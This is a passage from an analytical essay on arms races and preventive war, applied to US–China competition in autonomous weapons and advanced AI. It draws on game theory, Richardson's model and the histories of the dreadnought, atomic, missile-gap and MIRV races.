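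The last row of the table, in which war costs 0.7 a period, is closer to a war between nuclear powers. Fighting is then worth nothing, so the declining state keeps the peace no matter how fast its odds fall. The rising state would not want to fight at that cost either, so the assumption that it dictates terms from the second period on probably exaggerates the declining state's losses.

A state that would lose too much by fighting may still refuse to give up the prize, and may arm to keep it. Powell also compares the cost of arming forever to deter an attack with the cost of a war to remove the threat. Suppose the declining state in the example could keep its odds at 0.7, and 0.7 of the prize, by spending on weapons. If war costs 0.1 a period, it prefers weapons to war only if they cost less than 0.1 a period. If war costs 0.7, it will spend up to 0.6 on weapons, because its best alternative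 is now worth only 1. So the more destructive a war would be, the more a state will spend to avoid both fighting and giving way. The example leaves out that the rising state can spend more too, which could turn the build-up into an arms race.

### Declining powers that cut back

Declining powers have often chosen to pull back. MacDonald and Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) studied eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power went into acute decline relative to the others. According to the Belfer Center's summary, the declining power cut back its commitments in eleven to fifteen of them. Powers that fell faster cut back more. States in rapid decline tended to rely more on other states, spend less on their armed forces and avoid starting or escalating disputes. Parent, quoted in Notre Dame Research's *Joseph Parent on What Happens When Great Powers Decline*, called decline "one of the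 biggest causes of peace", because falling states knew that a fight would end badly for them.

A reviewer of their later book in Defense One (2018) doubted that these cases apply to the United States, because losing first place may differ from slipping from third to fourth. The historical record cannot settle the matter, because the top place has changed hands only once since 1870, from Britain to the United States, and the two countries were by then on increasingly good terms. MacDonald and Parent's finding suggests that American cuts would be modest, since at market rates the United States is declining slowly or not at all.

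A state that cuts back its commitments abroad can still enter an arms race. In the early twentieth century Britain left the Americas to the US Navy, allied with Japan and settled its colonial quarrels with France. It then concentrated its fleet in home waters against Germany and outbuilt the Germans in battleships. The Trump administration's pressure on European allies to take over their own defence could have a similar effect if the forces it frees go to the Pacific.

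### Powers that have peaked

Michael Beckley, whose measure of net power puts China well behind the United States, thinks a stalled China would be more dangerous than a growing one. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, Beckley (2023) argues that a long boom gives a rising state the means to disrupt the world order, and a long slowdown then gives it the motive. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* argues that past powers in this position became more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad as they tried to revive their economies. His cases include American imperialism in the late nineteenth century, the outbreak of the Second World War and Russia's aggression against Ukraine in 2014, according to an extract published by the John Locke Foundation.

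Michael Beckley's argument resembles the commitment problem, with China as the state whose odds of winning a war are about to fall. In *Danger Zone* (2022), he and Hal Brands argue that China's military power is still growing while its economy and population decline. The Maritime Executive's *Could China Become More Dangerous as It Declines?* describes a rapidly closing window for China to carry out its plans. This would make the late 2020s more dangerous than the 2040s, when Cebr expects China's economy to draw level with that of the US.

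Critics accept more of the argument's diagnosis than of its prediction. A review in Responsible Statecraft (2022) welcomed the attention to a peaking China but questioned the comparison with 1914 and 1941. Both comparisons are weak. Germany's economy was still growing quickly in 1914, and its generals feared Russia. Japan in 1941 had lost most of its oil imports to an American embargo and had reserves for perhaps two years, whereas American limits on chip exports have slowed Chinese industry without threatening to stop it. Another review, The American Conservative's *The Defining Decade*, raised the possibility that the United States would do just as well to let Chinese aggression exhaust itself as to confront it.

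A commentary from Tufts University adds that the United States and China trade far more than most of Allison's rivals did, so they can hurt each other through commerce instead of war. That protection is shrinking as tariffs push Chinese exports towards other markets. Scholars also disagree about whether rising, peaking or declining states are the most likely to start a war. Unless they agree on how to classify each case, almost any war between great powers can confirm one of the three theories.

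### Who do the two governments think is rising?

Chinese leaders usually say that China is rising. In January 2021 Xi Jinping told senior officials that time and momentum were on China's side, and party officials have repeated the slogan that the East is rising and the West declining. In March 2023 Xi sounded more anxious, accusing Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China. He has also rejected Allison's idea of a Thucydides trap, saying in Seattle in 2015 that there was no such thing, though great powers might create one for themselves through repeated miscalculation.

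American strategists mostly agree that China has risen but disagree on whether it will keep rising. Agee (2025), in a chapter for a US defence department institute, says that a rising power closes the economic and military gap with the leader and wants to reshape the international order. He finds that China "has clearly risen" by these measures. The Biden administration's 2022 National Security Strategy called China the only competitor with both the intent to reshape that order and, increasingly, the power to do so. The Trump administration's 2025 strategy described the two economies as near-peers. Beckley and Brands, who advise confronting China in the next few years, think its rise is ending.

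If Xi believes, as he told officials in 2021, that time is on China's side, he has good reason to avoid war and keep building up the PLA, and American officials who agree with him have reason to arm early. If he privately expects China to stagnate, he has less reason to put off a war. His speeches are poor evidence of what he believes, since a party leader is unlikely to tell his officials that their country has peaked.

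Disagreement about relative strength can be dangerous in itself. Fearon gives the example of Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at even. The Japanese knew from better intelligence and recent training how good their army was, but they could not prove it to the Russians without revealing how they meant to fight. The software in autonomous weapons poses the same problem, because a state cannot easily show what it can do without helping the other side counter it.

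### Preventive attack over advanced AI

Some analysts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks, to shift power quickly enough to cause a preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, argues that the risk depends on what shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring and whether they think conflict is coming anyway. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a later version, which puts the odds highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Fast change and a lasting lead for whoever develops AGI first would raise the odds further.

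Burdette and Demelash still conclude that war is unlikely, and they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting AGI. The commitment problem may explain this. A state with the only AGI has the better odds of winning a war but expects to lose that advantage, like the declining state in the example, whereas a state without AGI would have to attack a rival that may already be stronger.

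Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to act earlier, by sabotaging the AI projects of any state that bids for sole dominance in AI. They propose using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction, which is a reason to doubt that governments will go to war in time. It adds that policymakers might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

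Fearon himself doubts that AGI would change the nuclear balance. In a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that it would not make a reliable first strike or a perfect missile defence possible, because nobody could test either in realistic conditions and the other side could add decoys or other ways of delivering its warheads. In his view, even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still attack.

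The later version of the RAND paper recommends making an attack less likely to work, for example by dispersing AGI development among several hardened data centres so that no single strike could stop it. That would remove some of the temptation to attack, but would also make it harder for either government to force the other to stop development.

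## Why would two rival militaries build the same weapons?

The security dilemma can lead two governments to arm against each other even when both want only to be safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the best-known account of it. No world government protects states from one another, so each must defend itself. Unlike bars on a house's windows, the weapons a state acquires for defence can also threaten others. Before 1914, the navy that protected Britain's imports could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever the British intended.

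Jervis thinks the strength of the security dilemma depends mostly on what a state would lose by being caught unprepared. A state that could survive a surprise can wait for clear evidence of what its rival is building. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet surprise. Supporters warned that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain". De Garis applies the supporters' reasoning to soldier robots.

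His claim that a ministry cannot "afford" to fall behind looks too strong for the defence of either homeland. Fearon's point about AGI applies to robots too, since a lead in them would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that the more confident a country is that it could retaliate, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. But both sides might fight a war over Taiwan without nuclear weapons. A lead in drones could then affect who controls the island, so a ministry planning for that war has more to lose by waiting.

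Jervis thought the security dilemma was at its worst when attack is easier than defence and attacking and defending weapons look the same. If attack is easier, a state needs more than a dollar of defences to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, so it may do better to buy attacking weapons too, and each side gains by striking first. If the weapons look alike, a state that wants only to be left alone buys what an aggressor would buy, and neither side can tell the other's intentions from its purchases. When defence is easier and its weapons are distinct, a state can rely on something like forts and ignore much of what its rival builds. Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence is easier, and those beliefs may be wrong. European generals before 1914 expected attack to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

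### Do drones and AI favour the attacker?

In *Will the drone always get through*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues object that research has largely assumed, without testing it, that new technologies make attack easier. They also argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that drones are vulnerable to air defences, need costly equipment and trained operators, and can't hit what an enemy has hidden. They were writing before the war in Ukraine showed what large numbers of drones costing a few hundred dollars each could do.

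That war has mostly favoured the defence on land. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* describes a "kill zone" reaching 15 to 25 kilometres from the front, where drones threaten any soldier or vehicle that moves. Neither side has been able to manoeuvre on a large scale since late 2023. Some evidence points the other way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* gives drones much of the credit for Ukraine's recapture of about 200 square kilometres (78 square miles) in five days in February 2026, and for further gains in the spring. But the February gains were small compared with the well over 100,000 square kilometres in Russian hands.

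Military analysts have misjudged this sort of evidence before. After the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, early studies concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of the defence. Jervis reports that later work cast doubt on this, but he declined to say which view was right. Autonomy adds another uncertainty because, according to *Swords and Shields*, AI can help attackers find weak points and help defenders detect approaching attackers. Software that recognises a tank in sunshine may also miss one in fog or behind a tree.

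In the Taiwan Strait, geography also favours the defence, because an invader has to cross more than 100 kilometres of open water in large ships that are hard to hide. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, argue that drones could help Taiwan by raising an invader's losses and disrupting its supplies, provided that Taiwan buys them cheaply, can keep producing them in wartime and changes how its forces fight. American drones might serve the same purpose, but Chinese planners would see them differently because they could also strike ports on the mainland. Jervis described a similar problem in the years before 1941, when the United States could not defend the Philippines without threatening Japan, and Japan could not protect itself without threatening the Philippines.

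Uncrewed weapons are often hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon is a fort, because it can't move into enemy territory. A gun that protects a ship from missiles comes fairly close to that, but a long-range drone can strike either an invasion fleet or an airfield in the invader's country. Countries can use satellites and spies to estimate how many drones a rival has and how far they fly. Jervis expected peaceful states to get some warning of aggression, since weapons usually take time to build and are hard to conceal. But a software update that makes existing drones autonomous gives much less warning.

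Defensive work on AI can also produce offensive tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of programs that find software weaknesses, which help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states have a duty to develop AI-enabled weapons in ways that make a security dilemma less likely, because rivals who feel threatened will hurry to deploy their own. On present evidence, drones probably make it harder to take ground, and autonomy makes a rival's intentions less clear. Under these conditions, Jervis would expect mutual fear to cause some arming, though less than in Europe before 1914.

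### Two versions of the choice

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes de Garis's assumption easier to see. Suppose each country either builds autonomous weapons or holds back. The table ranks each country's outcomes from 1 (least preferred) to 4 (most preferred), with the American number first in each pair.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: China holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: China builds | Stag hunt: China holds back | Stag hunt: China builds |
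|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by building the weapons whether or not China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China builds. China faces the same choice, so both build and get 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. A government might rank the outcomes this way if it expected a large military advantage from being the only one with the weapons. The 2018 US National Defense Strategy suggested a similar expectation. According to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), its underlying theme is that the force quickest to adopt AI will hold an advantage.

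The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and one who runs off after a rabbit leaves the others hungry. In a stag hunt between the United States and China, each country likes mutual restraint best, perhaps because the weapons are expensive or liable to start a war by accident. The United States holds back if it expects China to hold back, and builds if it expects China to build. Either mutual restraint or a mutual buildup can last.

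The worst outcome in both games is to be the only country without the weapons, so de Garis's fear of falling behind fits either. His conclusion that both ministries will build follows only in the prisoner's dilemma, unless he also assumes that they distrust each other too much to hold back. He doesn't consider whether both might prefer that neither built. Jervis quotes a 1903 memorandum in which British army planners recommended building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. They compared a British railway, a Russian railway and one of each, but they too left out the possibility that neither country would build.

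In a stag hunt, how much trust a state needs depends on how much it would lose if its trust were misplaced. If the numbers in the table measure how much each outcome is worth, the United States should hold back whenever it thinks China is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If being the only one without the weapons were worth −4 instead of 1, the United States would have to be about 86 per cent sure that China would hold back.

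Restraint is also possible in a prisoner's dilemma if the two sides face the same choice year after year, since each can punish the other later. If a country values each year at 0.9 of the one before, as in the earlier example of preventive war, mutual restraint at 3 a year is worth 30. A country that builds secretly gets 4 a year until its rival finds out, and 2 a year after that. Cheating is worth 29.4 if the secret lasts six years, slightly less than restraint, and 30.4 if it lasts seven. Weapons that outsiders can count would rarely stay secret that long, but autonomous software might.

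Governments can also mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, called this a "perceptual dilemma", in which both sides most want mutual arms reductions but each believes the other most wants to be the only one armed. He accepted that the prisoner's dilemma had fitted American and Soviet preferences for much of the Cold War, but thought it no longer did. His evidence included a survey in which members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments estimated what the two superpowers' leaders wanted. An earlier study, Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, drew on a survey of the US Senate and on people standing in for Soviet politicians. Neither kind of evidence is strong, since politicians have good reason to say they want disarmament, and outsiders can only guess. The studies do show how easily two governments could arm without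 either wanting a lead.

Recent papers on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every task, also favour the stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States and China would both rather nobody built it, because it might start a war, escape control or disrupt their own politics. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two nearly equal states that still race if they fear a rival's lead more than a loss of control. A mutual pause becomes possible once they fear losing control enough. This reasoning applies less well to autonomous weapons, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both countries no matter who built it, while a faulty drone mostly endangers the people near it.

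Some governments may not want mutual restraint. In a game called Deadlock, each player prefers both sides building weapons to neither building them. Each round of the AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this form before counting the risk of disaster, because each player gets 2 if both are reckless and 1 if both are careful. China has fewer young recruits each decade, so it might want uncrewed weapons even if the United States had none. The US Navy might want them because its shipyards can't build enough crewed ships. Neither would then gain much from an agreement to hold back.

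### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who had driven ambulances in the First World War, described an arms race with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the two countries' military spending, and dx/dt is how fast x changes. The number k measures how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, and a measures how strongly the cost of its own weapons limits further spending. The number g stands for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

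Spending settles when both rates of change are zero. If the two countries are alike, this happens at x = y = g/(a − k). With k = 0.5, a = 1 and g = 10, each country settles at 10/0.5 = 20. If k rises to 1.2 and the other values stay the same, each country reacts to the other more strongly than cost restrains it, and spending keeps growing. If both start at 20 and t is in years, each spends about 140 after five years and about 467 after ten.

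| American k | Chinese k | g for both (a = 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 each |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 each |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 each |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 55 for the United States, 37.5 for China |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 10 | Growth without limit |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −10 | Both fall to zero if they start below 50 each, or grow without limit if they start above |

One country overreacting is not enough to cause a runaway race. Spending settles as long as the product of the two k values is less than the product of the two a values, and here the k values multiply to only 0.6 (1.2 × 0.5). In the last row, which resembles the stag hunt, g is negative, meaning that the two countries feel some goodwill, and they can disarm or race depending on how heavily armed they are at the start.

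Jervis's argument suggests that k depends on whether attack or defence is easier. When defence is easier, a country can restore its safety by spending less than its rival has just added. The rival's reply is smaller again, and the build-up dies out. Jervis was not surprised that Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914, when leaders believed that attackers had the advantage.

In Richardson's equations, governments react to what the rival spends today, without planning ahead or bargaining, and their spending can grow forever, although no real country can spend without limit. Since x and y are sums of money, the model can't show whether China answers American drones with drones or with jammers. It also leaves out software that changes a weapon at almost no cost, and wars elsewhere that make both countries spend more. The model assumes that each side knows what the other spends, but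 spending is hard to measure, and estimates of China's military budget conflict.

### Explanations that need no reaction

In the second and third rows of the table, both countries spend 20. They react to each other in the second row but not in the third, where a higher g alone brings their spending to that level. A researcher who saw only the spending could not tell the two cases apart.

A high g may have domestic causes. President Dwight Eisenhower warned in 1961 of the influence of a "military-industrial complex" of armed forces and arms makers. An armed service wants programmes that enlarge its budget and role. Companies need a new contract when a production line closes, a pattern the political scientist James Kurth called the follow-on imperative. Legislators want to protect the factories in their districts. Jervis thought cooperation especially difficult when such pressures make states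 value weapons for their own sake, even if those states are content with the status quo. Domestic interests can also slow the adoption of autonomous weapons, since many pilots would rather fly than supervise drones and many of the factories legislators protect make crewed aircraft. In China, officers and state-owned arms companies have their own reasons to support whatever the party leadership favours.

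De Garis expected robots and artificial brains to become the world's largest industry. He thought rival national institutions would build the brains, much as NASA and the European Space Agency run separate space programmes. Those agencies are a poor model for hostile defence ministries because they are often partners, and their programmes don't depend on fear of each other.

Another explanation is that both militaries have access to the same technology. Phones and other civilian products made small cameras, batteries and chips cheap, and engineers in many countries can combine them with software that recognises objects. If this explanation is right, countries that are not rivals of China or the United States should be building similar weapons, and they are. Turkey, Israel and South Korea all make drones or sentry guns with some ability to find targets. Shared technology explains when militaries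 build these weapons better than how many they build, because armies that can buy the same parts still buy very different quantities.

Armies also copy whoever seems most successful. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), expected competing states to imitate the military methods of the strongest. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, both Japan and Chile hired German officers to reorganise their armies, though neither was preparing to fight Germany. China began to transform its military strategy after watching the American victory in the Gulf War of 1991, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. China copied selectively, and also built large numbers of missiles to keep American ships at a distance. Weaker states normally copy the leader, but the leader can copy them too. In 2025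 the Pentagon unveiled a cheap attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, so a count of American drones will include some whose design owes nothing to China.

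## How did earlier races in new weapons unfold?

Britain and Germany competed in battleships before 1914. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in atomic bombs and long-range missiles, and then in missiles that carry several warheads each. For older build-ups like these, historians can compare what a government believed about its rival with the rival's own records, and the belief often turns out to be wrong. The United States and China are now both building hypersonic weapons, although analysts dispute whether this is a race.

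### Dreadnoughts, 1906 to 1914

In 1897 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took over Germany's naval office and began planning a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. He thought the British would make concessions rather than fight a fleet that, even in defeat, could sink enough of their ships to leave Britain exposed to France and Russia. Britain had good reason to watch any rival at sea. By 1900, 58 per cent of its people's calories came from overseas, and its policy was to keep a navy as large as the next two combined. Yet the first German navy law, in 1898, caused little concern in London, and the second, in 1900, worried mainly ministers and admirals.

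The competition sped up in 1906, when Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*. It had ten heavy guns, compared with four on earlier battleships, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, the standard reference book, rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships. This greatly reduced the value of Britain's long lead in older ships and let Germany start almost level in the new type. Tirpitz's attaché in London had reported the plans early in 1905, and by that autumn Tirpitz had decided to match them. He did so without consulting the chancellor, the foreign ministry or the treasury.

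Britain and Germany misread each other. Tirpitz assumed that British warships would stay scattered around the world and that Britain's quarrels with France and Russia would continue, but Britain settled those quarrels and brought most of its fleet home. He also thought London would hardly notice his 1908 law, which raised the German building rate from three large ships a year to four, and he assured the Kaiser that it looked as "small and harmless as possible". In December 1907 the British Admiralty had proposed cutting its own programme to one dreadnought and one armoured cruiser, but after the German law it asked for at least six dreadnoughts.

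Britain then greatly overestimated how fast Germany was building battleships. In autumn 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany had started an extra one. In fact, a shipyard had only asked for its 1909 contract early to avoid laying off workers in Danzig. Ministers also suspected Krupp, the German arms firm, of secretly stockpiling guns and armour. By March 1909 the Admiralty was warning that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by spring 1912 and might have 21. Germany had nine by then. The Liberal cabinet split over the cost of responding. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill wanted to spend the money on welfare, while the Conservative opposition, the Navy League and the arms industry campaigned for eight new ships under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The cabinet agreed to start four at once and four more if they proved necessary, and Britain built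 all eight.

Britain and Germany built very similar types of ship, and Germany got nearer to Tirpitz's target of two-thirds of the British number than the scare's outcome might suggest. When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had 20 dreadnought battleships and 9 battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour. Counts of the German total range from 17 to 22, probably because some include ships that were still being finished. That is between 59 and 76 per cent of the British number, but the fleet won Germany no concessions.

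The British and German governments both struggled to pay for their naval race. The British naval budget rose from about £31 million in 1907–8 to more than £51 million in 1914–15. Lloyd George included the dreadnoughts in his 1909 budget, and its new taxes set off a constitutional crisis. Britain was able to raise those taxes, but the German government could not get similar ones through the Reichstag, its parliament, and its debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow concluded that Germany could not afford both the largest army in Europe and the second-largest navy, and he resigned in July 1909.

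Tirpitz answered calls for a halt by saying that Germany had already invested too much to stop, and that the political coalition behind the fleet might react unpredictably if the government abandoned it. His argument prevailed for three more years. By 1912 Russia was rebuilding its army fast, and the next chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, moved money from the navy to the army. He also offered to accept British superiority at sea if Britain would promise neutrality in a war that Germany had not started. The British refused because they already had that superiority. In 1913 Tirpitz said he could live with a ratio of sixteen British battleships to ten German ones, and by 1914 the German navy was turning to submarines. Germany had largely dropped out of the race before the war began, mainly because it was more worried about a rival on land.

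### The atomic bomb and the missile gap

The United States began work on the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one. German chemists had split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists who had fled from Hitler knew how good their former colleagues were. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. In 1942 the US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion.

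The German army had looked at the same physics and decided early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. It handed the research back to civilian institutes, where a small group under Werner Heisenberg tried and failed to build a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944, American investigators following the advancing troops found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The Germans were also wrong about the Americans. When Heisenberg and his colleagues, by then prisoners in England, heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it.

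The discovery that Germany was not building a bomb did not slow the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left in late 1944 because the project had lost its original purpose, and he is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. Its director, General Leslie Groves, later testified that he had regarded the Russians as the real enemy almost from the start. The project fits the definition of an arms race badly because only one side was competing. It is better evidence for de Garis's claim that a large weapons programme is hard to stop.

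The Soviet Union did race to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to tell Stalin. Spies inside the Manhattan Project later supplied drawings, and the Soviet bomb of August 1949 closely copied the American plutonium bomb. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had thought mid-1953 the most probable date, so in this case the Americans underestimated their rival by about four years.

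They made the opposite error over intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that can carry a warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American estimates of the Soviet missile force grew quickly.

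| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs expected |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | US intelligence agencies | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | US intelligence agencies | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| October 1959 | Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist | 1,500 by 1963 |
| January 1960 | US Air Force | More than 800 by 1963 |
| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies | No more than 25 |

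In 1961 the Soviet Union had between four and ten intercontinental ballistic missiles, depending on whether one counts prototypes and test launchers. The United States had 57, so the "missile gap" that Senator John F. Kennedy had campaigned on since 1958 was actually in America's favour.

President Dwight Eisenhower had strong evidence at the time that the Soviet Union had no large missile force. U-2 spy planes had been photographing the country since 1956 without finding one. He would not publish the pictures, because the flights broke international law and he wanted to keep them going. The air force argued that the missiles must be in places the planes had not photographed, a claim no photograph could disprove. It had made a similar mistake a few years earlier, when analysts counted the bombers at one Soviet airfield and assumed that other airfields held as many. They had seen the entire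 fleet. The resulting "bomber gap" helped the air force build up to more than 2,500 bombers of its own.

Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental ballistic missiles. Its first, the R-7, needed up to 20 hours of preparation and a launch site too large to hide, so the Soviet Union had chosen to build only a few and wait for a better design. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that if there was a missile gap, it favoured the United States. The administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. President Lyndon Johnson admitted in 1967 that the country had built things it did not need to build, and had been "harboring fears we didn't need to harbor".

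Khrushchev's bluff hurt his own country by helping to provoke an American build-up, which the Soviet Union spent the 1960s trying to match. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBMs to America's 1,054.

Warhead numbers changed less regularly. The rounded figures below come from official American releases and from estimates by Hans Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group.

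| Year | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,300 (American peak) | 8,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 (Soviet peak) |
| 2025 | 3,700 | 4,300 |

Richardson's equations, in which each side's arms push up the other's, describe the US–Soviet nuclear race poorly. The Americans built most of their stockpile when the Soviet one was tiny. After 1967 they cut theirs by a quarter while the Soviet stockpile grew fivefold. This was partly because each country chose its numbers for its own reasons. In the 1950s the US Army, Navy and Air Force each wanted nuclear weapons, including shells, depth charges and anti-aircraft rockets, for every kind of fighting. The Americans later retired many of these, while Soviet forces tended to keep old warheads.

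*Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) estimates that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars. The Manhattan Project made up less than 0.5 per cent of that. Most of the money went on missiles, aircraft, submarines and defences rather than the warheads themselves. The race slowed as the Soviet economy failed and the two sides agreed to cuts, and it ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Both sides still had thousands more warheads then than they have now.

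### Missiles with several warheads

The United States moved first in the next stage of the competition, which was over missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). Such a missile carries several warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, or "bus". After the rocket burns out, the bus changes its speed and direction slightly before releasing each warhead, so that each falls on a different target. A 1961 air force study had already looked at putting several warheads on one missile. The Americans first tested MIRVs successfully in 1968 and deployed them in 1970 on the Minuteman III, which carried up to three warheads.

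The official reason for MIRVs was Soviet missile defence, since several warheads would overwhelm interceptors that could stop one. The Soviet Union was building a small missile defence around Moscow, but the much larger "Tallinn line", which some American analysts also took for a missile defence, turned out to be designed to stop aircraft. The United States kept installing MIRVs after a 1972 treaty limited both countries' missile defences.

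Much of the drive for MIRVs came from inside the United States. McNamara had capped the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, and the air force wanted more. MIRVs gave the air force more warheads within the cap and gave McNamara an argument against buying more missiles. The navy could put about ten warheads on each of its new Poseidon submarine missiles. Engineers already had a similar device for releasing several satellites from one rocket. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) stresses how many separate groups wanted the same technology for different reasons. Once 550 Minuteman IIIs were in place, the United States had more than 2,100 warheads on the same 1,054 ICBMs.

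The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them around 1975, about five years after the United States. A 1979 review of American intelligence estimates found that they had predicted the date fairly well but had underestimated how fast the number of Soviet warheads would grow and how accurate they would become. Soviet missiles were much larger than American ones, so they could carry more warheads. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 of its heaviest missile, the SS-18, each carrying up to ten warheads.

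Arithmetic shows why this alarmed American planners. Suppose, for illustration, that a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the missile silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses one missile to destroy 0.8 of the enemy's on average, and so disarms itself faster than its opponent. If each missile carries ten warheads and the attacker aims two at each silo, the chance of destroying a silo rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent, and one missile destroys 4.8 silos on average. At that rate, about 200 SS-18s could have destroyed 960 of 1,000 American silos, leaving the Soviet Union more than 100 of the missiles in reserve. In Jervis's terms, MIRVs made attack easier than defence for land-based missiles, and gave each side a reason to fire its missiles before losing them.

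The United States had therefore started a competition that favoured the Soviet Union's larger rockets. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when the Americans deployed the first MIRVs, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. American submarines could still have retaliated after an attack on the country's missile silos, so the danger was probably smaller than public debate at the time suggested. But fear of such an attack led the United States to build another missile, the Peacekeeper, which carried ten warheads. Successive governments planned to buy 200 and then 100, and Congress paid for 50. Each cost about $70 million, roughly six times the price of a Minuteman after adjusting for inflation. They entered service from 1986, and the air force retired the last in 2005.

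MIRVs outlasted the Cold War. A treaty that would have banned them from land-based missiles never took full effect. The United States cut its remaining Minuteman missiles to one warhead each by 2014 but kept MIRVs on its submarines. Russia and China still have them on land, and all the nuclear-armed states except Pakistan and North Korea have deployed them.

### Hypersonic weapons

Hypersonic weapons fly at five times the speed of sound or more and can manoeuvre in flight. Most of those in service or close to it are glide vehicles, which a rocket lifts and releases to glide towards the target. Others are cruise missiles with air-breathing engines. A ballistic missile's warhead is just as fast, but it follows a predictable arc, while a glider flies lower and can change course. Ground radar therefore detects the glider later, and the defender cannot be sure where it is going.

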